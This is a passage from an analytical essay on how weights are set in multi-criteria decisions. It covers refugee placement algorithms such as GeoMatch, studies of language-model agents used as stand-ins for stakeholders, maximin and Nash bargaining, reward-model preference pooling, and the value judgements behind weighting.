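They suggest serving people first if their chance of work is much the same everywhere, because their choices use up little of the room above the minimum. In a test on refugee data, this recovered a substantial part of the possible gain. But they acknowledge that it could systematically put people of some backgrounds near the back of the queue. Whoever designs the queue therefore has some control over the scheme, even when the authority has published the minimum.

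### The trade-off in American data

Acharya and colleagues simulated the mechanism for 561 refugee families who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016. They gave each city the number of families it had actually received. Nobody had asked the families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from earlier refugees' moves. They predicted how likely each family was to leave each city within 90 days and assumed it preferred the cities it was least likely to leave. In the simulation, each family ranked ten of these cities and was indifferent between the others.

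| Assignment | Average employment | Families in one of their top three places |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency did | 34% (observed) | Not reported |
| Choice, with a minimum too low to matter | 41% (predicted) | 25% |
| Highest employment | 52% (predicted) | 15% |

Going from the second row to the third adds 11 percentage points of employment and moves about 56 families out of their top three places. As the minimum rises, each additional point of employment moves more families out of their top three.

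The optimiser accounts for most of the rise in employment, from 34% to 41%, that seems to come from choice alone. When families could rank only ten cities, many ended up on hold, and the optimiser sent them where they were likely to find work. When families ranked every city, employment was 36%.

Besides the minimum, few families got a top-three place because they tended to want the same cities. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, so three-quarters missed out even when employment hardly constrained the result. Competition for the same places was stronger when the researchers applied the mechanism to 1,000 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee, whose inferred preferences had a correlation of 0.93. Maximising predicted test scores instead of following choice cut the share of pupils in a top-three school from 42% to 10%.

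### A minimum compared with a weight

A weighted sum could also combine employment and choice. Suppose Amina, Bilal and Celine each get 100 points for a first choice, 50 for a second and 0 for a third, and the authority adds the average of these points to the average chance of work, with equal weights. The placement with the highest total gives all three their first choice, and their average chance of work is 40%. This is below the authority's minimum, but the high scores on choice make up for it. The constrained mechanism does not allow this, however strongly people feel about where they live.

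A weight of 20% on choice gives the same compromise as the mechanism, but only while the predictions stay the same. If a recession halves everybody's chance of work, the differences between towns also halve. The points for choice don't change, so the same 20% weight now gives everybody their first choice. Average employment is then 20%, compared with 25% under the compromise. Employment can vary like this because a weight fixes only how much choice is worth in terms of employment, whereas a minimum fixes the level of employment and lets the amount of choice lost vary.

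Setting a minimum for average employment lets the trade-off between employment and choice vary, which has drawbacks. In the recession, a minimum of 45% would be impossible, since the best assignment reaches only 30%, and the authority would have to reconsider it. It could avoid this by defining the minimum as three-quarters of the best achievable average, which gives the original 45% in normal times and 22.5% in the recession. The authority could then keep the compromise. But a minimum would still rule out an assignment that fell just below it, even if people strongly preferred where it placed them, whereas a weighted sum could allow it.

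Refugees can also gain by lying under the weighted sum. With the original chances of work and a weight of 20% on choice, Bilal gets Y, his second choice. If he falsely ranks Y last, the assignment that sends him there scores lower, and he gets Z, his true first choice. Average employment drops to 40%. Under the constrained mechanism, the same lie would change nothing, because the computer would not assign him Z and X would already be taken.

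The minimum applies to the group's average, so it doesn't guarantee any individual a decent chance of work. Amina's chance in X is only 30%, which she may gladly accept because she chose the town, but her choice also leaves less room to accommodate Bilal's. The minimum guarantees the authority a level of average employment, and refugees' preferences can affect placements only within that limit.

An authority could instead guarantee that nobody gets their last choice and then maximise employment. In this example it would reach the same assignment, with an average of 50%, but in other cases the two guarantees would lead to different results. Choosing which objective to guarantee, and at what level, is therefore a value judgement. At a minimum of 40%, the three rankings alone determine the assignment. Above 50%, only the assignment with the highest employment qualifies, and the rankings have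 no influence. In the American data, the corresponding range runs from 41% to 52%. Acharya and colleagues let the authority see the whole curve and pick a point by its own criteria. The curve shows how many families would lose a preferred city for each extra percentage point of employment, but whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much the authority values each.

### Predictions that learn from discrimination

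If employers in the past refused to hire people from certain countries, a model trained on data from those years will predict poor job prospects for similar newcomers. Alajak and colleagues collected charts of how strongly each characteristic affected GeoMatch's predictions in the 35 Dutch labour market regions. Age, country of origin, language, sex and marital status ranked high, while work experience in particular industries ranked low. Even around the technology centre of Eindhoven, experience in automation and IT had less than a fifth of the effect of factors such as age or marital status. The consultancy Berenschot warned in an impact assessment that country of birth and language can stand in for ethnicity or religion.

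These charts are limited evidence about placement because they rank characteristics by how much they affect predictions, without showing whether the effect is positive or negative. Alajak and colleagues infer a bias towards men partly because "male" appears in the charts and "female" does not, but one yes-or-no variable covers both. A characteristic can also affect predictions without affecting where anyone is placed. If being older lowers someone's chance of work by the same number of percentage points in every region, the best assignment stays the same, just as the attitude score in the Villafranca software left the order of companies unchanged.

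Discrimination does affect placement when it lowers someone's chances by the same proportion in every town. Suppose Sara has a 60% chance of work in one town and 40% in another, and Omar would have the same chances if employers treated him fairly. Discrimination halves his to 30% and 20%. The optimiser now gives Sara the better town, because she would lose 20 points by going elsewhere and he would lose only 10, so past discrimination makes Omar less likely to be placed where he would do best. Alajak's worry that disadvantaged people will end up in places with poor prospects is reasonable. Utrecht University's summary quotes him as saying that a region goes to whoever has even a slightly higher chance there, which isn't quite right, because the optimiser compares how much each person would lose by going elsewhere.

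One reply is that predictions can also steer people away from discrimination. If employers in one region are unusually hostile to Somalis, the model will learn to send Somalis elsewhere, which helps them but also means the region doesn't have to change. Another reply is to remove the sensitive characteristics. The Immigration Policy Lab projected that GeoMatch would save the Dutch state €5.3 million a year, or €4.5 million without predictors such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues see the difference as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the project's business case. But by the same projection, about 85% of the savings would remain without those predictors, which makes it harder to justify keeping them. Stand-ins such as language would still be in the model, so an authority would still need to check how each group fares. It could also set a minimum for each group, at least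 equal to what that group could expect under the old placement system.

The headline of Schot and Davidson's (2025) Follow the Money article on GeoMatch, *Big data belooft statushouder betere baankans, maar tegenovergestelde blijkt*, claims that refugees get the opposite of the better job prospects they were promised. Alajak and colleagues' research identifies serious risks in the design, but it relied on documents and did not follow refugees to see whether they found work, so it supports a narrower conclusion.

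### Employment as the measure of success

The Dutch model counts a refugee as employed if she works for even one day, in a job of any quality, during the first 12 months after moving into her home. Alajak and colleagues contrast this with a wellbeing measure from the Dutch statistics office that requires at least 12 hours of work a week for six months. They also found that COA presents employment as a route to refugees' independence in its project plan, but stresses lower welfare costs and higher tax revenue on its public website.

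The developers could reasonably reply that most refugees want to work and that employment is one of the few outcomes governments record for everybody. According to the Global Compact on Refugees' page, the tool could pursue other integration outcomes if data were available, and the Swiss pilot covers three years instead of one. These points support using employment as one criterion, but they are a poor reason to treat it as a refugee's whole interest in where she lives. She may be better off living near her sister, even with a slightly lower chance of a job.

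The Dutch training data also leave out refugees who moved to another region, because the developers could not tell which region to credit for their later employment. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. Acharya and colleagues treated moving away as their best evidence of what refugees want, so the Dutch data omit the cases that would best show which placements people disliked.

### Choosing with little information

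In the American data, the average correlation between a family's inferred preferences and its predicted employment was only 0.03. This could be because newly arrived families know the names of two or three cities but nothing about their job markets, or because they care about other things. It could also mean that leaving a city within 90 days is a poor guide to preferences, since many families can't afford to move.

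There is evidence that following refugees' preferences can help them find work. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) found that asylum seekers in Switzerland were more likely to have a job if they lived near more people of the same background. A 10% larger network raised employment by 2% in the first years. But CPB's *Investeren in de arbeidsmarktintegratie van statushouders*, a policy brief by the Dutch government's economic research bureau, reports that refugees who move to another municipality are no more likely to find work there. They may have moved for family or housing, so this shows only that letting refugees move freely does not reliably raise employment.

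Acharya and colleagues propose telling families their predicted chance of work in each place before they rank the places. If this brought preferences closer to job prospects, the minimum would force fewer people away from the places they prefer. Families could also use knowledge that no database contains, such as a job offer from a cousin. The developers took a similar approach with an earlier version of GeoMatch in Canada, which nudged immigrants to look beyond the best-known cities. Alajak and colleagues would accept the tool at most as voluntary guidance of this kind, with a full explanation.

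Without such information, the mechanism gives refugees less influence than it seems to. It treats all the places a family leaves unranked as equally bad, and the guarantee that families can't gain by lying depends on that being true. A family that leaves a town unranked only because it has never heard of it may go on hold, and the mechanism will then choose the family's home by predicted employment alone.

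## Software that stands in for stakeholders

Asking people for their priorities is slow. The OPTN's public exercise on lungs ran for about two months, and the researchers in Pittsburgh worked with their participants for up to a year. A language model can produce a set of weights in seconds and update them whenever conditions change. Some researchers therefore assign each stakeholder's role to an agent, a language model instructed to act the part, and let the agents set the weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such weights are reliable enough to use.

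### Three agents and an appointment schedule

The main case is a clinic where one doctor sees a series of patients. Booking patients close together keeps the doctor busy but makes people wait. Spreading them out leaves gaps and can push work past the end of the session. The criteria are patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

Three agents, all running the same small model (Qwen3.5-4B), represented patients, the doctor and the scheduling staff. Boresta and colleagues linked the patient role to waiting, the doctor role to overtime and the staff role to idle time, because the agents' instructions stressed timely access, a sustainable workload and efficient use of the clinic's capacity respectively.

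In the elicitation stage, each agent rated the importance of the three criteria from 1 to 9. The researchers collected 20 sets of ratings per agent for each situation and dropped outliers. To get each criterion's weight, they divided its average rating by the sum of the three averages. Average ratings of 8, 4 and 6 would give weights of 44%, 22% and 33%. The researchers invented ten clinics and described each in a balanced version, a version with longer waits and a version with more overtime. In a fourth version, the agents got no description.

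The deliberation stage started from these averages and ran for three rounds, under three separate procedures:

- ratings only, in which agents saw each other's ratings and revised their own
- ratings and arguments, in which each agent also gave a one-sentence reason and an objection to another agent
- mechanical averaging, in which a formula moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round, without using the language model

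Boresta and colleagues asked whether the ratings change with conditions at the clinic, whether each agent still gives its own role's criterion more weight than the other agents do, how much the agents disagree, and whether allowing for uncertainty in the weights changes the schedule.

### Whether the agents kept their priorities

Before deliberation, agents sensibly rated waiting higher when waits were longer and overtime higher when there was more of it. In all 12 comparisons (three agents in four versions), the agent also gave its own criterion more weight than the other agents did. Exchanging messages weakened both patterns.

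| | Before | Ratings only | Ratings and arguments | Mechanical averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the waiting rating when waits are longer | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Rise in the overtime rating when overtime is higher | 2.51 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| Comparisons where the agent favours its own criterion | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Comparisons with no clear difference | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Comparisons where the agent favours it less than the others do | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

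When the agents had no description of the clinic, for example, the patients' agent at first gave waiting 14 percentage points more weight than the other two did on average. After three rounds of exchanging ratings, it gave waiting 3 points less than they did, even though every agent had instructions to stay faithful to its role and not to move merely to create consensus. Mechanical averaging kept the roles in order, but only because a formula that moves every agent towards the same average can't change their order.

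The agents drew more on one another's arguments than on conditions at the clinic. In the second and third rounds, 96% of valid responses cited another agent's earlier argument. When waits were long, only 9% of responses over the three rounds listed the average wait among the facts used.

### Compromise or loss of difference

If the agents had given up their roles in order to agree, their weights should have moved closer together. Without a clinic description they clearly did, and the typical gap between an agent's weight and the group's average fell from 6.1 to 3.5 percentage points. With long waits, the gap fell only from 4.7 to 4.1 points after the agents exchanged ratings, and barely at all after they exchanged arguments. With high overtime, it roughly doubled, from 2.2 points to more than 4. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because the starting weights were averages of 20 responses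 and the later ones came from single responses in whole numbers. The agents still disagreed, but no longer according to their roles.

The average weights also moved further than any compromise between the starting positions would have taken them. When overtime was high, nine-tenths of the starting weights on waiting were between 23 and 33%, but the average rose to 40.5% after the agents exchanged arguments. The average weight on overtime fell to 41.8%, below its starting range of 45 to 53%. When waits were long, the average weight on waiting also rose above its starting range.

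This looks like the drift that Boresta and colleagues cite from earlier simulations of political debates, in which agents moved from their assigned roles towards the model's default positions. But the deliberation prompts were worded differently from the first prompts, and none of the three procedures had agents rate the criteria again without seeing the others' ratings. The weights may therefore have changed for reasons other than the discussion.

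### What happened to the schedule

Whatever its cause, the shift was large enough to change who waits. Boresta and colleagues applied the weights to one 300-minute session with seven patients and 291 minutes of work. The table gives the patients' total waiting time, in minutes, in the schedule that the average weights selected.

| Version of the clinic | Starting ratings | Mechanical averaging | Ratings only | Ratings and arguments |
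|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 86 | 86 | 23 | 23 |
| No description | 72 | 72 | 50 | 23 |
| Longer waits | 72 | 72 | 23 | 23 |
| More overtime | 86 | 86 | 50 | 50 |

The 86-minute schedule has no idle time or overtime, while the 23-minute schedule has 25 minutes of idle time and 16 of overtime. So in every version, deliberation shifted the result from favoring the doctor to favoring the patients, without input from any patient or doctor.

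To allow for uncertainty, Boresta and colleagues replaced each criterion's average weight with a range covering the middle 90% of the agents' weights. They then chose the schedule with the best worst-case weighted total across those ranges. This robust rule picked a different schedule in 10 of 16 cases. All 10 new schedules had less waiting and more idle time, and eight also had more overtime. In one case, after the agents had exchanged arguments about the high-overtime clinics, the new schedule cut waiting from 50 minutes to 23 and added 10 minutes each of idle time and overtime. This improved the worst-case total by 4.4% but made the total at the average weights 3.2% worse.

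A robust rule can't correct ratings that were collected by asking the wrong question. The agents rated importance without seeing any schedule or knowing how many minutes were at stake, which is the mistake that swing weighting is meant to prevent. Without input from the agents, the researchers later divided waiting time by 120 minutes and the other two criteria by 60, so at equal weights a minute of waiting counted half as much as a minute of overtime.

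### Choices that depend on the order of the options

Boresta and colleagues also inferred weights from choices, using two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Agents in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager compared plans for a hospital's minor injuries unit in pairs and chose one from each. Each plan listed an average waiting time and the unit's weekly opening hours, and shorter waits required longer hours. The agents saw every pair in both orders.

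The 9B model mostly chose whichever plan came first. Its agents picked the same plan in both orders for only 19 to 26% of pairs. In a separate check where one plan was better on both counts, they chose the worse plan 6 times out of 30, always when it was listed first. The 27B model always chose the better plan in this check, but when the plans involved a trade-off, its agents still chose the first one in 69 to 82% of cases. After accounting for the order of the plans, waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict the choices for only two of the six combinations of model and role.

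The improvement from 9B to 27B suggests that the leading commercial models, which are much larger, might do better still. But a model that chose the same plan every time could still be wrong about what patients want, and Boresta and colleagues did not compare any agent with real people.

### Compromises that no weights can reach

Four of the eleven hospital plans cannot score highest under any fixed weights, although no other plan beats them on both waiting time and opening hours. The robust rule chose one of these four for two roles whose inferred weight on waiting could have been anything from 0 to 100%. That plan has waits of about 90 minutes and 46 opening hours a week.

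A smaller example shows why a weighted sum misses such plans. Two parties score three plans, and w is the weight on party A.

| | Party A | Party B | Weighted sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 100 | 0 | 100w | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − w) | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 |

One of the first two plans always totals at least 50, so plan 3 never wins. Job B lost in the invented job example for the same reason. As the weight on A passes 50%, the choice jumps from the plan that gives B everything to the plan that gives A everything. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that almost every set of positive weights selects at most one combination of scores, so ties between different outcomes are rare. Here the only tie is at exactly 50%.

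The weighted sum has a good defence when the parties face the same decision every week. They can alternate between plans 1 and 2 and average 50 points each, which is better for both than plan 3. The defence is weaker for a one-time decision, such as where a refugee family will live. A coin toss would give each party the same expected 50 points, but one would end up with nothing.

### Maximin and the Nash product

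Maximin compares plans by their lowest score and chooses the plan where that score is highest. It selects plan 3, because the worst-off party gets 45 instead of 0. (A floor of 40 for each party, similar to the minimum in the refugee procedure, would leave the same plan as the only candidate.)

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the plan that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

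Here u₁ and u₂ are the parties' scores, and d₁ and d₂ are what each would get if they failed to agree. If d₁ and d₂ are both zero, the product is 2,025 for plan 3 and zero for the others. The product is zero whenever one party gains nothing, however much the other gains.

Maximin picks the plan whose worst-off party scores highest, however much the other parties lose. With ten parties, it ranks a plan that gives everyone 11 points above one that gives nine parties 90 points and the tenth 10. It is also very sensitive to a party with extreme scores, such as party A in the next table, which rates everything low.

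| | Party A | Party B | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 4 | 5 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 300 |
| Plan 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 400 |
| Plan 6 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 300 |

Maximin picks plan 6, A's favourite. As long as A's scores stayed below B's, it would follow A's ranking whatever B thought, so the harsher rater would dominate the outcome. An unweighted sum picks plan 4, B's favourite, because B's scores vary more. The Nash product picks plan 5.

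If all of A's ratings are multiplied by six, plan 6 now has the highest sum and plan 5 becomes the maximin choice, but plan 5 still has the highest Nash product. Multiplying one party's ratings by a constant multiplies every plan's product by the same number, so the plans' order can't change. This is an advantage when nobody knows whether one person's 10 means the same as another's 60.

The Nash product's main drawback is that it favors parties with more bargaining power. Suppose one plan scores 60 for A and 35 for B, and another scores 45 for each. With fallbacks of zero, the first plan has the higher product, 2,100 to 2,025. If B could get 30 points by walking away, the second plan has the higher product, 675 to 300. A job seeker or a small food pantry with nowhere else to go would have a fallback near zero and so get less. The product also gives great weight to small gains near the fallback.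 With fallbacks of zero, raising one party from 1 point to 2 can justify cutting the other from 100 to 51.

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but doesn't settle on one set of weights. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* describes choosing the option whose worst result across all plausible weights is the best, so stakeholders needn't agree on the weights. If results are measured as a share of the best total available at each weight, plan 3 always gets at least 45%, while plans 1 and 2 can fall to zero. Somebody still has to decide which weights are plausible, and that decision can change which plan wins. If everyone accepted that A's weight was between 60 and 70%, plan 1 would win.

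### Choosing among the rules

If each rule has a different cost, a designer might test several and keep the best. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built a framework for doing this:

1. One model predicts the outcome of each possible action, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan.
2. A separate model for each stakeholder predicts, from 0 to 1, how desirable that stakeholder would find each combination of action and outcome.
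3. Candidate rules use these predictions to choose actions. They include the plain sum, maximin, the Nash product and other compromises, along with rules that serve a single stakeholder or ignore stakeholders altogether.
4. The framework measures each rule on several metrics, such as accuracy, profit and fairness between groups. It rescales each metric so that the best rule gets 1 and the worst gets 0, multiplies by weights that the user sets, and adds up the results. The rule with the highest total makes future decisions.

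The first case study used real loan records from Lending Club, an American lender. The possible actions were to grant the loan, grant a smaller amount or refuse, and the stakeholders were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. The second used data from a randomised experiment on whether home visits improved infants' cognitive test scores, and its stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent.

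In the loan study, rules with a single objective tended to do well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity, which compares how groups fare, and their recommendations covered a narrower range of actions. Better predictions improved these rules' accuracy and profit but didn't clearly change how the compromise rules compared with each other. Changing what the stakeholders wanted had a larger effect. The conflict between performance and fairness sharpened in a version where the bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment and the applicant wanted approval regardless of repayment.

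Vineis and colleagues discuss these results metric by metric and don't name an overall winner in either case. Their experiments vary the stakeholders' rewards, the prediction model and the amount of training data, but not the weights in the final score, so they don't show how much the winner depends on those weights. Under the formula, it can depend on them completely. If one rule is best on profit and worst on fairness, and another is the reverse, the metric with the larger weight decides between them. A user who cares mostly about profit could end up with a rule that serves only the bank.

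The final score also has the weakness that the compromise rules were meant to avoid. Like plan 3, a rule that scored 0.45 on both profit and fairness would lose to one of the two extremes whatever the weights. And because the scales run from the worst candidate to the best, adding a very poor rule can reverse the order of the others, as adding job E did with the vacancies.

Vineis and colleagues also consider stakeholders who misreport what they want. They derive a limit on how far a rule's final score can fall if a coalition shifts its reported rewards by up to a given amount. The limit depends on constants that they leave unspecified for each rule, so it doesn't yet show whether maximin or the Nash product is easier to manipulate.

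### Pooled preferences in model training

The language models behind such agents have already been through a similar process of combining preferences. In a common method of training, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to score answers from their choices. As Boresta and colleagues note, these reward models have the same structure as the formula they used to infer weights:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

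Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose 80% of the people making comparisons prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. If the developers pool the comparisons, the best fit puts A ahead by 1.39 points. A model trained only to maximise this score would then always give answer A, so the minority would never get its preferred answer, instead of getting it a fifth of the time. An answer C that both groups ranked second would also lose to A, by 80 to 20. Because each comparison counts the same, the reward model's scores can't reflect the possibility that the minority cares more.

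Developers could fit a separate reward model for each group and apply maximin to the scores. That would protect the minority, but the harshest rater could again dominate the result. Answers are less scarce than donor lungs, so a model could sometimes give each group the answer it prefers. That doesn't help when everyone must share one answer, such as a single set of weights for a clinic.

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined whole models instead of pooling preferences in one. They contacted 236 researchers, collected 61 models from academic labs and connected up to 32 of them in 14 ways. The best systems beat conventional models by up to 15% across 15 tasks. Contributors can also withdraw their models, which gives them some control that people whose answers are pooled don't have.

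Keeping the models separate doesn't by itself protect a minority. One of the most successful methods chooses an answer by majority vote, and another averages the models' internal parameters and keeps a contribution only if it raises test performance. Feng and colleagues report that the combined systems are especially good at representing diverse cultures and values. Their tests include questions about cultural knowledge and about which values a situation involves, but a system could answer both kinds well and still follow the majority when groups want different things. The stakeholders here are researchers who train language models, a much narrower group than the people who use them.

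### Who is represented

When a model represents patients, the person who writes its instructions decides much of what it argues for. In the clinic study, the patients' agent also represented intake, the clinic's own reception work, although the two can have different interests. Its instructions told it to focus on timely access while recognising that capacity and the provider's workload also matter. This built a concession into the patients' position before the deliberation began. Writing these instructions is a way of controlling the scheme that is harder to notice than setting a weight.

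A single agent also hides differences within the group. A retired patient may not mind waiting half an hour, while someone on hourly pay loses money. Asking the agent 20 times doesn't give the views of 20 patients, because the variation comes from one model's randomness. The ranges in the robust rule therefore measure how much the software's answers vary rather than how much patients disagree. The food-rescue models at least learned from the answers of particular people, who could inspect the models and object.

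Vineis and colleagues face the same problem because they wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves, basing them on plausible stereotypes and adding some random noise. They say rewards should ideally come from real stakeholders or objective measures of impact. Until the rewards come from those sources, the framework shows how different rules would balance the interests its designers imagined.

But somebody has to speak for people who can't speak for themselves. The infants in the health study couldn't state a preference, so their parents' interests stood in for theirs. Human representatives can also do this poorly, as did the professionals who advised on the Villafranca weights without any job seekers present. An agent costs little to consult and could help designers find a missing criterion or notice that a schedule makes patients wait 86 minutes. The agent doesn't have to be right for these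 uses, because a person can check its suggestions.

Letting the agent's ratings set the weights does require those ratings to be accurate, and there is no evidence yet that they are. Boresta and colleagues propose asking agents and real stakeholders the same questions, then comparing their answers and the decisions that follow. Even a close match would need rechecking as the clinic and its patients changed. Patients whose agent misjudged them would still need a way to find out and overrule it.

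## Why choosing weights is a value judgement

Even a software agent that predicted patients' priorities perfectly could not settle how much those priorities should count against the doctor's. The argument that no technique can settle this runs as follows:

1. The objectives conflict, so no option is best on all of them.
2. No fact about the options fixes how much of one objective is worth how much of another.
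3. Any set of weights therefore expresses a judgement of value.

Choosing weights is a value judgement because the weights in a weighted sum set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, cite a 1987 analysis in which Becker, Denby and colleagues ranked 329 American metropolitan areas on climate, health, security and economic performance. Changing only the weights could put any of 134 areas first and any of 150 last, and 59 areas were in both groups.

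Facts can determine the weights if the criteria serve only to predict a single outcome. A hospital that wants to predict one-year survival can calculate from earlier patients' outcomes how many points to give age or lung function. But no record shows how much weight survival should get relative to distance. The lung committee's simulations showed how many waiting-list deaths a heavier weight on urgency would prevent, but not whether preventing them was worth giving lungs to patients with poorer prospects after a transplant.

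Decancq and Lugo trace the gap between facts and values to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The argument can hold even if values are more than opinions. If there is a true answer to how many miles one day of life is worth, it is a truth about value, which people would have to find by moral reasoning rather than by measuring the options.

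Designers have tried to avoid the choice with equal weights, statistics, past decisions and averages of opinions.

### Equal weights

The best defence of equal weights is that we lack a reliable way to choose others. When Mayer and Jencks combined ten kinds of hardship into one measure in 1989, they wanted to use the public's priorities but had "no reliable basis for doing this". Maggino (2009), in *How to define a weighting system for composite indicators*, adds that if the weights are always equal, people can argue about which criteria to include, which is simpler than arguing about percentages. Informed people may also support equal weights. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to weight the parts of the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. The average answer did not differ statistically from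 the index's equal weights.

Equal weights still imply trade-offs, some of which few people would choose deliberately. Decancq and Lugo calculate that the index then treated an extra year of life expectancy as worth nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium, but only $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. Because the income scale was logarithmic, an extra dollar added fewer points in a rich country, so it took more dollars to match a year of life. The researchers in the survey had judged only the weights, not the trade-offs that resulted from them.

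The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designers divide the list into criteria. Suppose the employment centre in the invented job example replaced accommodation flexibility with two criteria, one for changes to the building and one for changes to working hours. Each of the five criteria would then have a weight of 20%, but accommodation would have 40% in total.

### Weights from statistics

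Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of criteria that captures the most variation among the options. Its main attraction is that designers can't adjust the weights to favour a result they want. But the method gives higher weights to criteria that rise and fall together, and correlation is a poor guide to how much those criteria matter.

Kovacic's *Step 5 Weighting methods*, training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), shows how the weights in the European Skills Index depend on the method used to set them. The index rates countries on developing people's skills, getting people into work and matching their skills to jobs. Principal component analysis gives matching a weight of 23%, because it correlates least with the other two. The index's adjusted weights give it 40%, but neither figure measures how much good matching is worth.

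The method fails for jobs A, B and C. It gives the four criteria weights of almost the same size, but the weight for efficiency has the opposite sign from the other three. The mathematics doesn't determine whether efficiency or the other three get the minus sign. If efficiency gets it, C comes first, and if the other three get it, A does. Either way, the formula penalises a job for being better at something a stakeholder wants.

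Another statistical method bases weights on frequency. Desai and Shah proposed weighting each item in a poverty index by the share of people who have it, because going without something feels worse when nearly everyone else has it. This is a reasonable way to measure poverty, but it depends on a judgement about which losses matter. Applied to workplace accommodations, it would give a high weight to adjustments that most employers already make and a very low weight to a sign-language interpreter.

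"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each option whichever weights produce its highest total, usually with a minimum weight on every criterion. It is easier to defend than other statistical methods because nobody can complain that the weights reflect someone else's priorities. If the options are countries, one that has spent its money on health gets credit for it. But a country may do well on a criterion because doing so is easy rather than because its people value it.

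The minimum weight can also decide the result. Suppose that in the job example every criterion must get at least 10% of the weight, and the other 60% may go to whichever criterion a vacancy scores best on. Job D, which offers a disabled worker no accommodation, then comes first with 85 points, ahead of job A with 79.5. D benefits because accommodation gets only 10% of its weight. Raising the minimum to 23% puts A narrowly ahead, so whoever sets the minimum is choosing between the two jobs.

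### Weights from past decisions

Analysts can also infer weights from earlier choices, as they did when they applied revealed preference analysis to the old lung rules. One argument for this method is that people who make real decisions have to live with the consequences, while survey respondents do not. Past decisions can also reflect practical knowledge that experienced staff would struggle to express as percentages.

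However, using the inferred weights for new decisions requires someone to judge that the old decisions were good enough to repeat. Weights inferred from the Pittsburgh food-rescue dispatchers' choices would have preserved the uneven pattern that the charity wanted to change. The OPTN didn't need to approve of the inferred lung weights, because it used them as a baseline for deciding what to change.

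Market prices are another record of past choices. Economists can estimate how much income people give up for better health or a lower risk of death, and convert these estimates into weights. Decancq and Lugo report that Foster and Sen considered such prices inappropriate for comparing well-being, because prices are not meant for that purpose. Prices also depend on what people can afford, so a single mother may pay less for after-school care than a wealthy couple even though she needs it more.

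### Averages of stakeholders' opinions

If weights must express somebody's values, the people affected have a strong claim to supply them, and averaging their answers stops any one person from imposing their own values. The choice of weights may not matter much. Guio and colleagues compared poverty across European countries, using weights based on how many people considered each item a necessity. According to Decancq and Lugo, switching between these and other weights had little effect on the countries' ranking.

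Where opinions differ more, the result can depend on the type of average used. Suppose three stakeholders would give efficiency weights of 5%, 10% and 60%, with the rest shared equally among the other criteria. The mean weight for efficiency is 25%, which ranks job A first, while the median is 10%, which ranks job C first. Two of the three stakeholders would rank C first using their own weights, so using the mean overrules a majority.

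An average can also hide a disagreement that people ought to discuss. Kovacic describes a panel of 42 experts who distributed points among the parts of a poverty assessment tool. The Chinese experts' views differed greatly from the others' on ten parts, and he advises caution about averaging such judgements. The method used to obtain weights can also change the result. ODI, a British think tank, cites research by Marra and colleagues on a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, in which the estimated cost of an extra year in good health varied by more than 100% depending on the instrument used to weight aspects of patients' health.

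Some researchers infer weights from how closely income, health or work is associated with life satisfaction, instead of asking people for them. They still have to decide which influences count. If religious people report greater satisfaction, an analyst can treat religion as part of well-being or remove its effect, and the data don't determine which is right.

Danielson (2023) notes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, but stakeholders don't always need to agree on exact weights. If everyone accepted that efficiency should carry no more than 15% and the other criteria should share the rest equally, C would beat A at every permitted weight. But choosing the range is still a value judgement, and Decancq and Lugo explain that a range may leave some options unranked.

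### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's interests in the first place. His aggregation theorem of 1955 concerns rankings of lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out a version with three conditions:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
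- The overall ranking, from a moral point of view, satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Under these conditions, a weighted sum can represent the overall ranking:

W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + ... + βₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, β₁ is its weight, and so on. The utilities come from how people rank gambles. Suppose a job seeker gives her best possible job a utility of 1 and her worst 0. If she considers a third job as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, it has a utility of 0.7.

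This result is substantial because it derives addition from conditions that don't refer to addition. Anyone who prefers to maximise the lowest score or the product of the scores has to reject one of the conditions, as some critics do. If two patients have equal claims to one pair of lungs, a coin toss scores no higher in total than giving the lungs to the first patient. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer.

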